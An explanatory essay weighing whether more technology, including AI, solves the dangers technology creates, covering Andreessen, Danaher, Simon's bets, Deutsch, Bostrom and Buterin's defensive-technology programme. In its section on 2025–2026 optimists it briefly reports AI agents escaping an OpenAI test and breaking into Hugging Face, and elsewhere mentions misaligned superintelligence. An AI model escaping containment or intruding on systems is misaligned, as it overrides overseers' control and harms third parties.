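# Technological optimism: does more technology, including more intelligent machines, solve the dangers technology creates?

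## What the belief says and what would make it true

Technological optimism is the view that people can expect technology to improve the human condition, even after accounting for its risks. The strong view, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) stated in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, is that there is "no material problem", "whether created by nature or by technology", that more technology cannot solve. He added that artificial intelligence (AI) is "best thought of as a universal problem solver". Earlier that year, he had written on the site of his firm, a16z, that AI would not destroy the world and might save it.

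This argument predates the AI industry. In the early 1970s, a group of self-described Malthusians (after the economist Thomas Malthus, who feared that population would outgrow the food supply) called for drastic measures against the scarcity they expected, and technological optimists answered that there was little need to worry. In *The Un-Easy Case for Technological Optimism*, the legal scholars Krier and Gillette (1985) judged that the optimists won because neither side could prove its case, so people believed what they wished, and most people wish to be optimistic. A claim as broad as Andreessen's could end in the same stalemate unless someone splits it into narrower claims that evidence can support or weaken.

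Some critics define techno-optimism in a way that makes it wrong. In *Techno-Optimism in Innovation Law and Policy*, the law professor Peter Lee (2026) defines it as an "asymmetrically positive view of innovation" that plays up benefits and plays down harms. That may well describe how American patent policymakers talk, which is Lee's main subject, but it is little help in finding out whether techno-optimists are right.

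Arguments for the strong view often rest on evidence for a weaker claim, such as that technology has done more good than harm so far. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), takes Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* as the model case. Pinker argues that life expectancy, child mortality, infectious disease, poverty and much else have improved greatly over the past 250 to 300 years. A reader can accept all of this and still think that the improvement will end, or that one danger has no solution, since technology can do far more good than harm overall and still do great harm in one area. The essay *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* compares Andreessen's philosophy to early economic theories, which were often right when they were written but are sometimes disastrously wrong today.

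Hardly anyone disputes the other weaker claim, that some technology can reduce some dangers, and vaccines prove it. The strong view covers every danger, so a single failure would refute it, and a list of successes supports it only as a track record supports a forecast. Andreessen's list of solved problems (starvation, darkness, cold, heat, isolation, pandemics) is weaker evidence still, because those problems came mostly from nature and the dispute is about problems that come from technology.

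### Two philosophical definitions

Danaher defines optimism as the stance that good prevails over bad. A technological optimist also holds that technology plays a key role in bringing this about. A strong technological optimist thinks good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. A moderate one thinks good is more likely than not to prevail, with technology playing an important part. A weak one thinks only that good could prevail by a small margin, and that technology matters but isn't decisive.

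Danaher thinks that expecting technology to make things better is not enough for optimism. If the only change in a miserable world were that everyone got an extra ice cream each week, its future would be better than its present, but this would not be grounds for optimism. Requiring a substantial improvement means deciding whether that is ten times better, a hundred times better, or some other amount, and he thinks the least arbitrary threshold is the point at which good overtakes bad.

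The philosopher Peter Königs, replying to Danaher in 2022, thinks this gets the concept wrong. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely an optimist about technology, even if she has no opinion on the world's overall balance of good and bad. So is someone with high hopes for a single invention, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Königs also argues that people debate technological optimism because they have to decide whether to speed technology up, regulate it or stop it. That decision depends on whether technology will make things better or worse, not on the overall balance of good and bad. This seems right, at least where the subject is danger.

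His own account also considers risk. Nobody knows exactly what a technology will do, so Königs looks at the range of possible outcomes and at how desirable and how probable each one is. An optimist about a technology thinks this range is favourable, meaning that people should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo, while a pessimist thinks it is unfavourable.

Königs considers a technology with about an 80% chance of doing good on balance and about a 20% chance of causing human extinction. A person who believes these numbers expects the technology to turn out well, since that is the likelier result. Königs still counts her as a pessimist about it, because she should not want it to arrive at those odds. He remarks that if somebody declared himself optimistic about AI because it had only a 20% chance of destroying civilisation, we would take it for a cynical joke.

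Königs gives no calculation, but a rough one shows how lopsided the case is. Let B be the value of the benefit if all goes well, and L the loss if humanity dies out. With an 80% chance of the benefit and a 20% chance of extinction, the expected value of going ahead is 0.8B − 0.2L, which is positive only if B is more than a quarter of L. If we count only the lives of the roughly eight billion people now alive, a 20% chance of extinction amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths, and the good outcome would have to be worth two billion lives to break even. It would have to be worth much more if we also counted the future generations who would never exist.

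The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the account. If the risk of extinction is p, the break-even point is B/L = p/(1 − p), so a benefit worth a hundredth of L would justify a risk of just under 1%. Many people would refuse that bet. Königs concedes the difficulty and leaves open how small the risk of extinction would have to be before we should welcome superintelligent AI. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about whether to be optimistic.

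On Königs's account, a technological optimist does not have to hold the strong view. She may think the odds are favourable overall and still expect a few dangers to go unsolved. The strong view is a claim about each danger, so testing it means checking them one by one.

### Four conditions

More technology can remove a given danger only if a fix exists, people find it before the harm becomes irreversible, they use it, and its side effects are smaller than the harm it removes.

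Usually nobody can rule out that a technological fix exists, but physics does set limits. Danaher discusses entropy. According to present science, the energy available for useful work keeps shrinking, and the universe will end up cold and lifeless. The philosopher Dan Weijers has suggested that advanced technology might let life escape into new parts of the universe, an idea Danaher calls very speculative. Entropy is therefore a material problem with no known solution, so the strong view, read literally, is unproven. But the end of the universe won't affect anyone alive today, and the practical question is whether fixes exist for dangers on a human timescale.

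It is harder to show that a fix will arrive in time. Danaher reports an objection by Michael Keary, who examined models of climate policy and found that modellers often assume smooth, steady technical growth. Keary argues that past growth was uneven, with revolutions separated by idle periods, and that some breakthroughs came from pure luck. If he is right, nobody can promise a fix by a given date. For many harms, a late fix is still useful. A cure that arrives ten years late helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, but a fix that arrives after extinction has nobody left to help.

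A protection also has to be used. The deployment lag is the time between its invention and its use by most of those who need it, and Andreessen gives an example of a long one. He calls nuclear fission a "silver bullet" for zero-emissions energy and regrets that the United States never built the thousand nuclear plants that President Nixon called for in 1973. If he is right about fission, a fix for part of the climate problem has existed for half a century, and people have not used enough of it. Andreessen blames the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule of holding a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. A defender of the strong view could reply that the obstacle was political, and that the view covers only "material" problems. But the carbon dioxide is in the air whatever the obstacle was, and since someone always has to decide to use a device, on this reading no failure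 to use one could count against the view.

Danaher reaches the same conclusion by looking at institutions. A society needs ways to generate ideas, select among them and put the selected ones into practice. Markets select what is profitable, democracies what is popular, scientists what survives testing, and regulators what fits the rules. None of them selects specifically for what does the most good, though Danaher allows a rough correlation. The economist Paul Romer makes a related point about climate change in *Conditional Optimism*. He writes that progress comes from things people do, so optimism is no reason for complacency.

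The remaining condition concerns side effects. Optimists reply that another technology will solve each one, but this reduces the harm only if each fix creates a smaller problem than the one it removes. If each new problem is half as large as the last, five fixes reduce the harm to about 3% of its original size. If each is 10% larger, the harm is 61% larger after five fixes. People also have to live with the current harm while they wait for the next fix.

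Whether the belief is true also depends on what one measures. Danaher cites a favourite example of the optimists, the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams when it was introduced in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Each can now needs 85% less aluminium, but total use falls only if people use less than about 6.7 times as many cans. The critics Alexander and Rutherford, whom Danaher also cites, argue that total use often rises while use per unit falls.

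The four conditions apply to one danger at a time, but Andreessen's claim covers every danger, including those nobody has met yet. People rely on the claim when they go ahead with a risky technology because they trust that a fix will come. That trust is justified only if technology solves such problems *reliably*, with all four conditions holding in case after case, and if there is good reason to expect this beforehand. If each condition holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it have held, all four hold in about 66% of cases. Even a 99% success rate per danger gives only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred independent dangers without a failure. A society can absorb failures such as oil spills or faulty brakes and learn from them, but it could not learn from a failure that ended human history, so a high average success rate offers little reassurance about dangers of that kind.

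Danaher concludes that nobody can defend the strong forms of technological optimism, at least about the future. He instead defends a modest form, which holds that technology may help good to prevail, that this depends partly on collective effort, and that believing it makes people more likely to make the effort. His evidence for the last claim comes from studies of individuals, including patients with HIV or breast cancer, who tended to do better when they believed in their own capacity to do well. Extending this to whole societies is a stretch, because confidence there could just as easily lead to neglect. Still, modest optimism requires less proof than the strong forms because it doesn't assume that a fix will arrive.

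### Four positions

Andreessen holds the strong view that more technology will solve the problems technology creates, and that more intelligent machines will make this more certain.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks that protection depends on people deliberately speeding up defensive technology, which makes it easier to prevent, withstand or recover from harm than to cause it. Whether this works depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If stopping a thousand-dollar attack costs a million dollars, the balance heavily favours the attacker, and it doesn't change if both sides' tools become cheaper at the same rate.

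Other critics doubt technical fixes in general, arguing that they often move a problem elsewhere or create a new one. A technical fix is a device or process that reduces a social or technical problem with little or no change in people's behaviour. The physicist Alvin Weinberg championed the idea under the name "technological fix".

The remaining position makes an exception of superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Its adherents hold that even a good record with past technology does not carry over to such a machine. Their chief worry is misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Misuse is a separate danger, and one that Andreessen accepts. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) quotes him agreeing that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things,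 while denying that AI will come to life and kill us. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss an "alignment survival story", in which AI systems become extremely powerful and humanity survives because people succeed in aligning them with human values. One of their challenges to this story is that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones. A superintelligent system that acted on such goals could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, so people would need the fix before they built the system.

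## The case that more technology solves every problem technology makes

To argue that fixes will keep arriving, holders of the strong view usually begin with the historical record. In 1800, more than four in ten of the world's children died before their fifth birthday. By 1990 about nine in a hundred did, and in 2023, on United Nations estimates, fewer than four in a hundred. Worldwide life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 in 2023. These figures already include the many deaths from coal smoke, car crashes and two industrialised world wars. An optimist can fairly say that if technology created problems faster than people solved them, death rates should reflect that by now.

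Death rates record only the harms that have happened, though, so they leave out the risk of a nuclear war in 1962 that could have killed hundreds of millions of people. About 4.8 million children under five also died in 2023, most of them from causes that medicine can already prevent or treat. The gains are also recent. Andreessen opens his manifesto with a passage from the writer Marian Tupy, who points out that people were foragers for 290,000 of our species' 300,000 years and that living standards began to rise quickly only in the eighteenth century. That timing explains why optimists credit technology, but it also means that their evidence comes from less than a thousandth of human history.

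So the record needs an explanation, some account of why people keep solving problems and why they should go on doing so.

### Scarcity and invention

The economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that shortages usually leave everyone better off than if they had never occurred. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to look for new deposits, recycle, use less and invent substitutes. The "ultimate resource" of his title is human inventiveness, and a growing population brings more inventors as well as more consumers. Andreessen adopts this argument and goes further, writing that the world could quite easily hold 50 billion people.

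The biologist Paul Ehrlich thought the opposite. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) had warned that population was outrunning food and resources. In 1980 Simon invited him to pick any raw materials, and any date more than a year away, and offered to bet that their inflation-adjusted price would fall. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later, Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more than $1,000 after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less.

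The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88. Chromium fell only from $3.90 to $3.70, but after inflation that was a drop of about 40%. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost nearly 58% of its value.

Simon was also lucky. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that he would have won the same bet in only 38.4% of the other ten-year windows between 1900 and 2008. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. The choice of materials also matters, since the economist Mark Perry found that a broad commodity index fell in real terms between 1934 and 2013. One decade of metal prices is therefore a poor test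 of Simon's theory, though none of this means that metals are running out.

Simon's mechanism has a more serious difficulty with dangers that technology creates, because it starts with a price. Copper's owners charge more when it is scarce, but nobody owns the atmosphere, so a factory that emits carbon dioxide faces no rising bill unless a government imposes one. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, and he concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. That ratio is good for the public once an invention exists, but inventors who can keep only a fiftieth of the value of a protective device will leave many worthwhile devices uninvented.

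Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that they expected to get worse by 2004. Most of these, such as global temperature, carbon dioxide, tropical forest, the number of species and deaths from AIDS, had no market price. Simon refused. He said that he was predicting better performances at the next Olympics, while they wanted to bet on the weather and the condition of the track. His objection is fair for cropland per person, which can shrink because farmers have become better at growing food, but it seems not to apply to AIDS deaths, which measure human welfare directly.

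Simon would have lost on 11 of the 15. AIDS is also a clear case of deployment lag. Doctors had effective drug combinations by 1996, but worldwide deaths kept climbing until about 2004. Most of the people who needed the drugs lived in countries that could not afford them.

### From "soluble" to "solved in time"

The physicist David Deutsch makes a more ambitious argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He says that people with the right knowledge could bring about any conceivable physical change that the laws of nature don't forbid. If no amount of knowledge could ever achieve some change, he reasons, that regularity would itself be a law of nature, so the change would be forbidden. Only missing knowledge therefore stands in the way of a cure or safeguard that no law forbids, and Deutsch concludes that all evils come from a lack of knowledge.

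This is probably the best argument for the first of the four conditions, that a fix exists. It also applies beyond devices, because knowledge in Deutsch's sense includes knowing how to run a society. So if politicians block a fix, that is another problem people have yet to learn how to solve.

A problem can be soluble for centuries before anyone solves it. Nothing in physics prevented people from treating plague with antibiotics in 1348, but Europeans didn't know how, and the Black Death killed somewhere between a third and a half of them. Streptomycin, an antibiotic that cures plague, arrived six centuries later, in the 1940s.

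Let K be the time people need to find the knowledge to fix a harm, B the time they need to build the fix and spread it, and H the time until the harm becomes irreversible. People are safe only if K + B < H. Deutsch's argument shows that there is knowledge to find, but it puts no upper limit on K, so it doesn't show that they will find it in time.

Deutsch's own theory of knowledge makes K harder to estimate. He holds that nobody can foresee the content of future discoveries, because anyone who could would already have made them. This supports Keary's doubt about promised dates. Deutsch accepts this, and describes optimism as a way of explaining failure rather than prophesying success. Andreessen ends his manifesto with Deutsch's line that we have a duty to be optimistic because the future is "open, not predetermined". That is a good reason to make an effort, but the effort can also fail if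 the future is open.

Deutsch makes a good case that permanently halting progress would not be safe either. Nature has its own dangers, and a society that stops learning will sooner or later meet a disease or an asteroid that it doesn't know how to stop.

But Deutsch's division of changes into possible and impossible applies to harmful changes too. If physics allows a virus deadlier than any in nature, anyone with the right knowledge can make it. A defender can reply that open societies learn faster than fanatics because they are better at correcting their mistakes. That may be true, but arguments about what physics permits can't establish who will learn what first.

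### Dangers that nobody foresaw

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more concerned with dangers that nobody has thought of yet. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he compared anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, with resilience, which means building the general capacity to cope with whatever goes wrong. Resilience takes money, skills, knowledge and spare equipment. Anticipation costs money even if the predicted danger was never going to come, and it does nothing about dangers that nobody predicted. Wildavsky also observed that the same thing tends to create both safety and danger. A vaccine protects millions of people and injures a few, so a strict precautionary rule will keep out protections along with hazards. He thought that richer societies are safer, and that rules that slow the growth of wealth can cause more deaths than they prevent.

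He is right when repairing the disasters that happen costs less than preventing all the ones that might. Suppose a country can name 100 possible disasters, each with a 2% chance of happening, and preventing each one costs $1 billion. Preventing them all costs $100 billion. On average two will happen, so if each costs $10 billion to repair, waiting and repairing costs about $20 billion, which is far cheaper. If each costs $100 billion to repair, waiting costs about $200 billion and prevention is cheaper. In general, preventing a danger pays when its probability times its damage exceeds the cost of prevention. Resilience therefore works best against dangers that are improbable or hard to identify, and that leave most of society intact. It fails against a danger that kills everyone, even if that danger is fairly improbable.

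Real disasters partly support Wildavsky. In January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti, on most estimates. The next month an earthquake of magnitude 8.8, which released hundreds of times as much energy, killed about 500 people in Chile, a much richer country. The Haitian earthquake struck close to a crowded capital, which explains some of the gap. Wealth explains some of it too, but Chile used some of its wealth to enforce strict building codes, which are a form of prevention. Wildavsky would not have objected to this, since he recommended anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

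### The example of computer viruses

Human attackers, unlike earthquakes, adapt to the defences people build. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used computer viruses as his example of this kind of danger. When viruses first appeared, people feared that these self-copying programs would become sophisticated enough to wreck the networks they spread through. Programmers responded with antivirus software and security updates, which Kurzweil compared to an immune system, and by 2005 he judged the damage to be a small fraction of the benefit of computers. The industry had hardly any regulation, and defenders could respond within days or even hours. He hoped that defences against engineered diseases, and later against self-copying nanomachines, could develop in the same way.

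Kurzweil used computer viruses as a guide to deadlier threats, and he answered the objection that viruses rarely kill anyone. Their low lethality, he argued, made more people willing to release them and led society to put less effort into stopping them than it would put into stopping something lethal.

That reply is reasonable about effort, but it leaves out recovery. An office can wipe an infected computer and restore its files from a backup, but nobody can bring back a dead person. A software update can also reach millions of machines overnight, while a vaccine takes longer because it needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

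Kurzweil acted as though defence needed deliberate effort. In October 2005 he and the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus had been a mistake, and they called for a crash programme to develop defences against new viruses. He was also less optimistic than Andreessen about hostile AI. In his book he doubted that any purely technical strategy could protect people from it, since a greater intelligence would get around whatever a lesser one had devised.

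### Intelligence and the cost of delay

Andreessen calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress". In his view, ideas solve problems and intelligence produces ideas, so more intelligence should solve more problems, whether it comes from better-educated people, people working with machines or the machines themselves. If he is right, thinking machines would add to the number of inventors as Simon's extra people did, but much faster. Others in the industry were making similar claims. The week the manifesto appeared, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told critics who wanted to stop AI that it was "not the problem but the solution" (Fortune, 2023).

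The argument works best for problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as many cancers. It works less well when people know of a solution but don't use it, which is Andreessen's own complaint about nuclear power. Intelligence also helps people who want to do harm, so its effect on safety depends on whether it helps them more than it helps the people trying to stop them.

Andreessen concludes that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. He gives car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as examples, and calls such deaths "a form of murder". "Murder" is a stretch, since a company that postpones a product is not doing what a murderer does. But if advanced AI will eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million annual deaths, each year of delay means about six million more deaths, and anyone who asks for a delay should explain what it would achieve.

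Delay might lower the risk of human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a year's delay that results in six million more deaths breaks even if it lowers that risk by 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300. In general, the break-even reduction is fD/N, where D is the number of deaths each year, f is the share of them that AI would prevent, and N is the number of people alive. Even if AI could prevent every death, the break-even reduction would be only 0.75 percentage points. So anyone who thinks the risk is several per cent, and that a year of safety work would remove a good part of it, should accept the delay.

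Optimists could answer that nobody can measure such small changes in risk, and that a pause in one country might let a rival get ahead, which would lead to deaths without improving safety. These are fair objections to a particular pause, but they don't establish Andreessen's claim that *any* deceleration of AI will lead to deaths.

Andreessen's high estimate of AI's benefits does not settle whether more technology will solve the problems technology creates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects almost as much from AI as Andreessen does. In a September 2026 essay that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also called on the industry to slow down.

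The calculation also assumes that a year's delay in building AI delays its benefits by a year. Some of Andreessen's more recent arguments suggest otherwise. According to a16z's summary of an April 2026 interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, because the world is messy and has eight billion people in it. Two months later, in *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a conversation with Girishankar, he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, including regulation and policy choices. If hospitals take ten years to adopt what AI can already do, a one-year pause in building stronger systems may cause few additional deaths, and reforming the hospitals would save more lives than avoiding the pause.

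### Optimists in 2025 and 2026

Andreessen's outlook has changed little since the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a discussion in which the two defended the manifesto. That spring Andreessen dismissed stories of AI destroying jobs as "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom", according to a hostile account in Common Dreams, *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*. He also said that programmers who use AI now work longer hours than ever because they get so much done. In June, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he attributed many common fears of technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity.

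The next month, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later paused some of its training for about two weeks. In September, Amodei published his call to slow down, citing this incident and early signs that AI systems were helping to improve themselves.

Several of the people with most to gain from fast progress agreed with him. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* lists OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among his supporters. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed outside evaluators, while asking for the benefits of AI to spread faster. None of them had given up on technology. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, but he thought development should go more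 slowly than it could, because safeguards are expensive. The AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus had said something similar in 2023, replying to the manifesto that he was a techno-optimist too and that long-term optimism did not require ignoring the risks.

Opponents of a slowdown mostly avoided saying whether technology would solve the problem. President Trump said the United States could not risk giving up its lead over China. The investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving because it would protect the leading companies from competitors who were catching up.

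David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI until March, said in August 2025 that the doomers' predictions were wrong. A year later he too questioned the companies' motives, but according to Asianet Newsable he also said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models really were dangerous. That position is hard to reconcile with the belief that any deceleration leads to deaths.

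Shortly before Amodei's essay came out, Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused AI companies of stressing security dangers because they planned to sell security products. The Indian Express quotes him as saying, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Huang had an interest in the matter, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on. But if he was right, his point is also a difficulty for the strong view. Andreessen relies on markets to produce the fixes, and a company that can sell the fix has less reason to avoid causing the problem, or at least some reason to exaggerate it.

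In October, Altman told Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI because the benefits justify it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). A technological optimist in the ordinary sense can believe that. But it differs from Andreessen's claim, because if more technology could be relied on to remove the harm, there would be much less need to accept it.

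## The case for building defensive technology first

Many people agree with Andreessen that technology can counter the dangers it creates, but think it will do so only if people choose which technologies to develop first. For example, a vaccine can prevent a pandemic if it is ready before the virus spreads, but one that arrives a year later can only shorten the pandemic.

Speeding up all research equally shortens the time between a weapon's arrival and the arrival of a defence against it, but eliminating that gap requires defensive research to go faster relative to weapons research. Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence in fifteen, so that people are exposed for five years. If all research goes twice as fast, the weapon arrives in five years and the defence in seven and a half, so people are still exposed for two and a half years. If only defensive research speeds up,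 and goes 50% faster, the weapon and the defence both arrive in year ten.

### Shields against self-copying machines

The engineer Eric Drexler made an early version of this argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected nanotechnology to produce machines the size of molecules, including "replicators" that could copy themselves. If a replicator escaped and fed on living matter, it might spread faster than anyone could stop it. Drexler proposed "active shields", swarms of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs. He thought the shields had to be in place before anyone could make such replicators, so he wanted researchers to develop the shields early, in sealed laboratories.

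Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, thought the shield would itself be dangerous. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he wrote that nothing could prevent it from "developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". He expected the same trouble with shields against engineered diseases and robots, and argued that the technology needed for such strong defences would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop.

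Most people's immune systems leave their own bodies alone, so "nothing could prevent it" goes too far. But some people develop autoimmune diseases, and humanity survives because everyone else is healthy. There is only one biosphere, so a planetary shield would have to work without a serious error from the start.

Joy's alternative was relinquishment, or giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. That precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be even harder for technologies with commercial uses, and would need inspections on an unprecedented scale.

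### Changing the order of invention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development". Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, doubted that bans alone could prevent dangers that could end human history. In the key passage, reprinted in Nielsen (2024), *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, he argues that someone will probably break a ban on a profitable technology. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with self-copying machines. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, so Bostrom argues that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological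 weapons for as long as possible.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written several commentaries on these ideas, thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. He points out that the locks on his house are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at the University of Oxford refined the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it, which they call safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A method for making a virus spread more easily, for example, increases risk. A safety technology makes a risky technology less dangerous, as when a DNA printer blocks requests for smallpox genes. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines and air filters, protect people from the resulting harm. A substitute gives the same benefit at lower risk. To study how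 a deadly virus enters cells, for example, researchers can use a "pseudovirus" that carries the virus's outer proteins but cannot multiply.

The distinction matters because these protections affect different people. A careful laboratory will buy the DNA printer with the safety check and use the pseudovirus, but a terrorist will look for an old printer without the check and won't want a harmless substitute. Air filters work whatever the attacker wants, and also against natural diseases. This is probably the best reason to give defence a special place among the ways of reducing risk.

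### Buterin's programme

Vitalik Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with much of it, including the claim that delaying technology by even a decade would be very harmful. He also accepts that when "version N" of a civilisation's technology creates a problem, often "version N+1 fixes it".

But Buterin credits successes such as the recovering ozone layer and cheap solar panels to deliberate action, not to an unstoppable "techno-capital machine". The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it through treaties such as the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to pay for the research.

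Companies did most of the work of making solar panels cheap, but that doesn't refute Buterin, who wants people to direct markets rather than replace them. He disagrees with Andreessen about what happens without that direction. If the fix comes only when people push for it, telling them it will come anyway could make them push less.

Buterin calls his programme d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He divides defence into four fields, of which one concerns large physical things, one concerns small physical things, and two concern information.

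He considers sturdy infrastructure the most underrated technology for large-scale physical defence, ahead even of missile interceptors. He argues that more people would probably die in a nuclear war from broken supply chains than from the blasts and radiation. Tools that keep a town's food, power and internet running would therefore save many lives and be of little use to an attacker. His example is Starlink, the satellite network that helped keep Ukraine online after Russia's invasion.

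His plans for biological defence are the most detailed. He wants cleaner indoor air, sewage monitoring that detects outbreaks early, cheap tests, and vaccines that people around the world could make locally and take as a nasal spray within a month of an outbreak. His model is the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning the water.

In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that comes to nothing. Air filters have already slowed the virus, and 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket air tester detects it and stay at home if they test positive. He gives no calculation, but the story is at least arithmetically plausible. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters cut this to 1.5. If 60% of people then reduce the spread they cause by 60%, the average falls by 36%, to 0.96, and an outbreak shrinks when the average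 is below one. No single measure would be enough, but together they can stop the outbreak because their effects multiply.

Cyber defence covers attacks where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, such as the theft of a password. Buterin lists secure chips in phones, browsers that wall off each website from the user's files, and zero-knowledge proofs. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For instance, a person could prove that she is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen she is.

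Information defence covers cases where people disagree about who is in the wrong, such as arguments over misinformation. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where users write corrections to posts. The site publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it as helpful. He admits he is stretching the word "defence", since some of these tools mainly help well-meaning people reach agreement.

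### Why he thinks easy defence protects freedom

Buterin argues that people govern themselves more freely where defence is easy. Switzerland could leave much power to its cantons and voters partly because mountains made it hard to invade. He sees the opposite on the open steppes of Eurasia, where armies could ride for weeks without meeting an obstacle. When defence is hard, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules.

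Geography is weak evidence that easy defence helps freedom. Afghanistan is mountainous but has little freedom, and the Netherlands is free despite being flat. Buterin himself gives another counterexample when he says he doesn't want defence like that of medieval lords in their castles. Castle walls protected lords from their peasants as well as their kings, so easy defence helps freedom only if ordinary people have the defences. This is why decentralisation is a separate part of his programme.

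Buterin's argument about punishment is more convincing. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that divides money among public projects according to how many people donate to each. After a dispute over who deserved the money, he proposed letting people pay to *reduce* a project's share, and many participants hated it. He concluded that large groups are good at rewarding but bad at punishing, so they tend to leave punishment to a central authority. Good defences reduce the need for such an authority to intervene. Secure computers give the police less reason to read everyone's messages in search of hackers, and quick vaccines give governments less reason to impose lockdowns.

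*d/acc* argues that if people dropped the emphasis on defence but kept the rest of its programme, many groups would have powerful weapons and nobody would be safe. There would be a constant risk of catastrophe, and someone could at any time offer protection and then stay in power for good.

Without decentralisation, the central authority might cause the disaster. Buterin's example is Covid, which he thinks may have come from government-funded research (its origin is still disputed). He also blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne. An extreme case of central control is Bostrom's later thought experiment in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously records sound and video for machines to check.

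Many people seem to share this distrust. Buterin ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it, and the majority chose to wait in all nine. But Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's followers tend to look for alternatives to state-run money, so one would expect this result.

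Slowing down would deny people the benefits of new technology and give an advantage to anyone who cheated. Buterin accepts that slowing down can work for a time, and counts the limited spread of nuclear weapons as a success, but he doesn't think it can work forever.

### If there is too little time

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people who worry about AI safety. They said humanity could build all of these defences if superintelligence were fifty years away, but if it were perhaps six years away, humanity would also have to slow down the dangerous work, which would mean regulations that upset powerful people. His 2023 essay had no specific plan for this, although Bostrom's original definition included delaying dangerous technologies as well as speeding up good ones.

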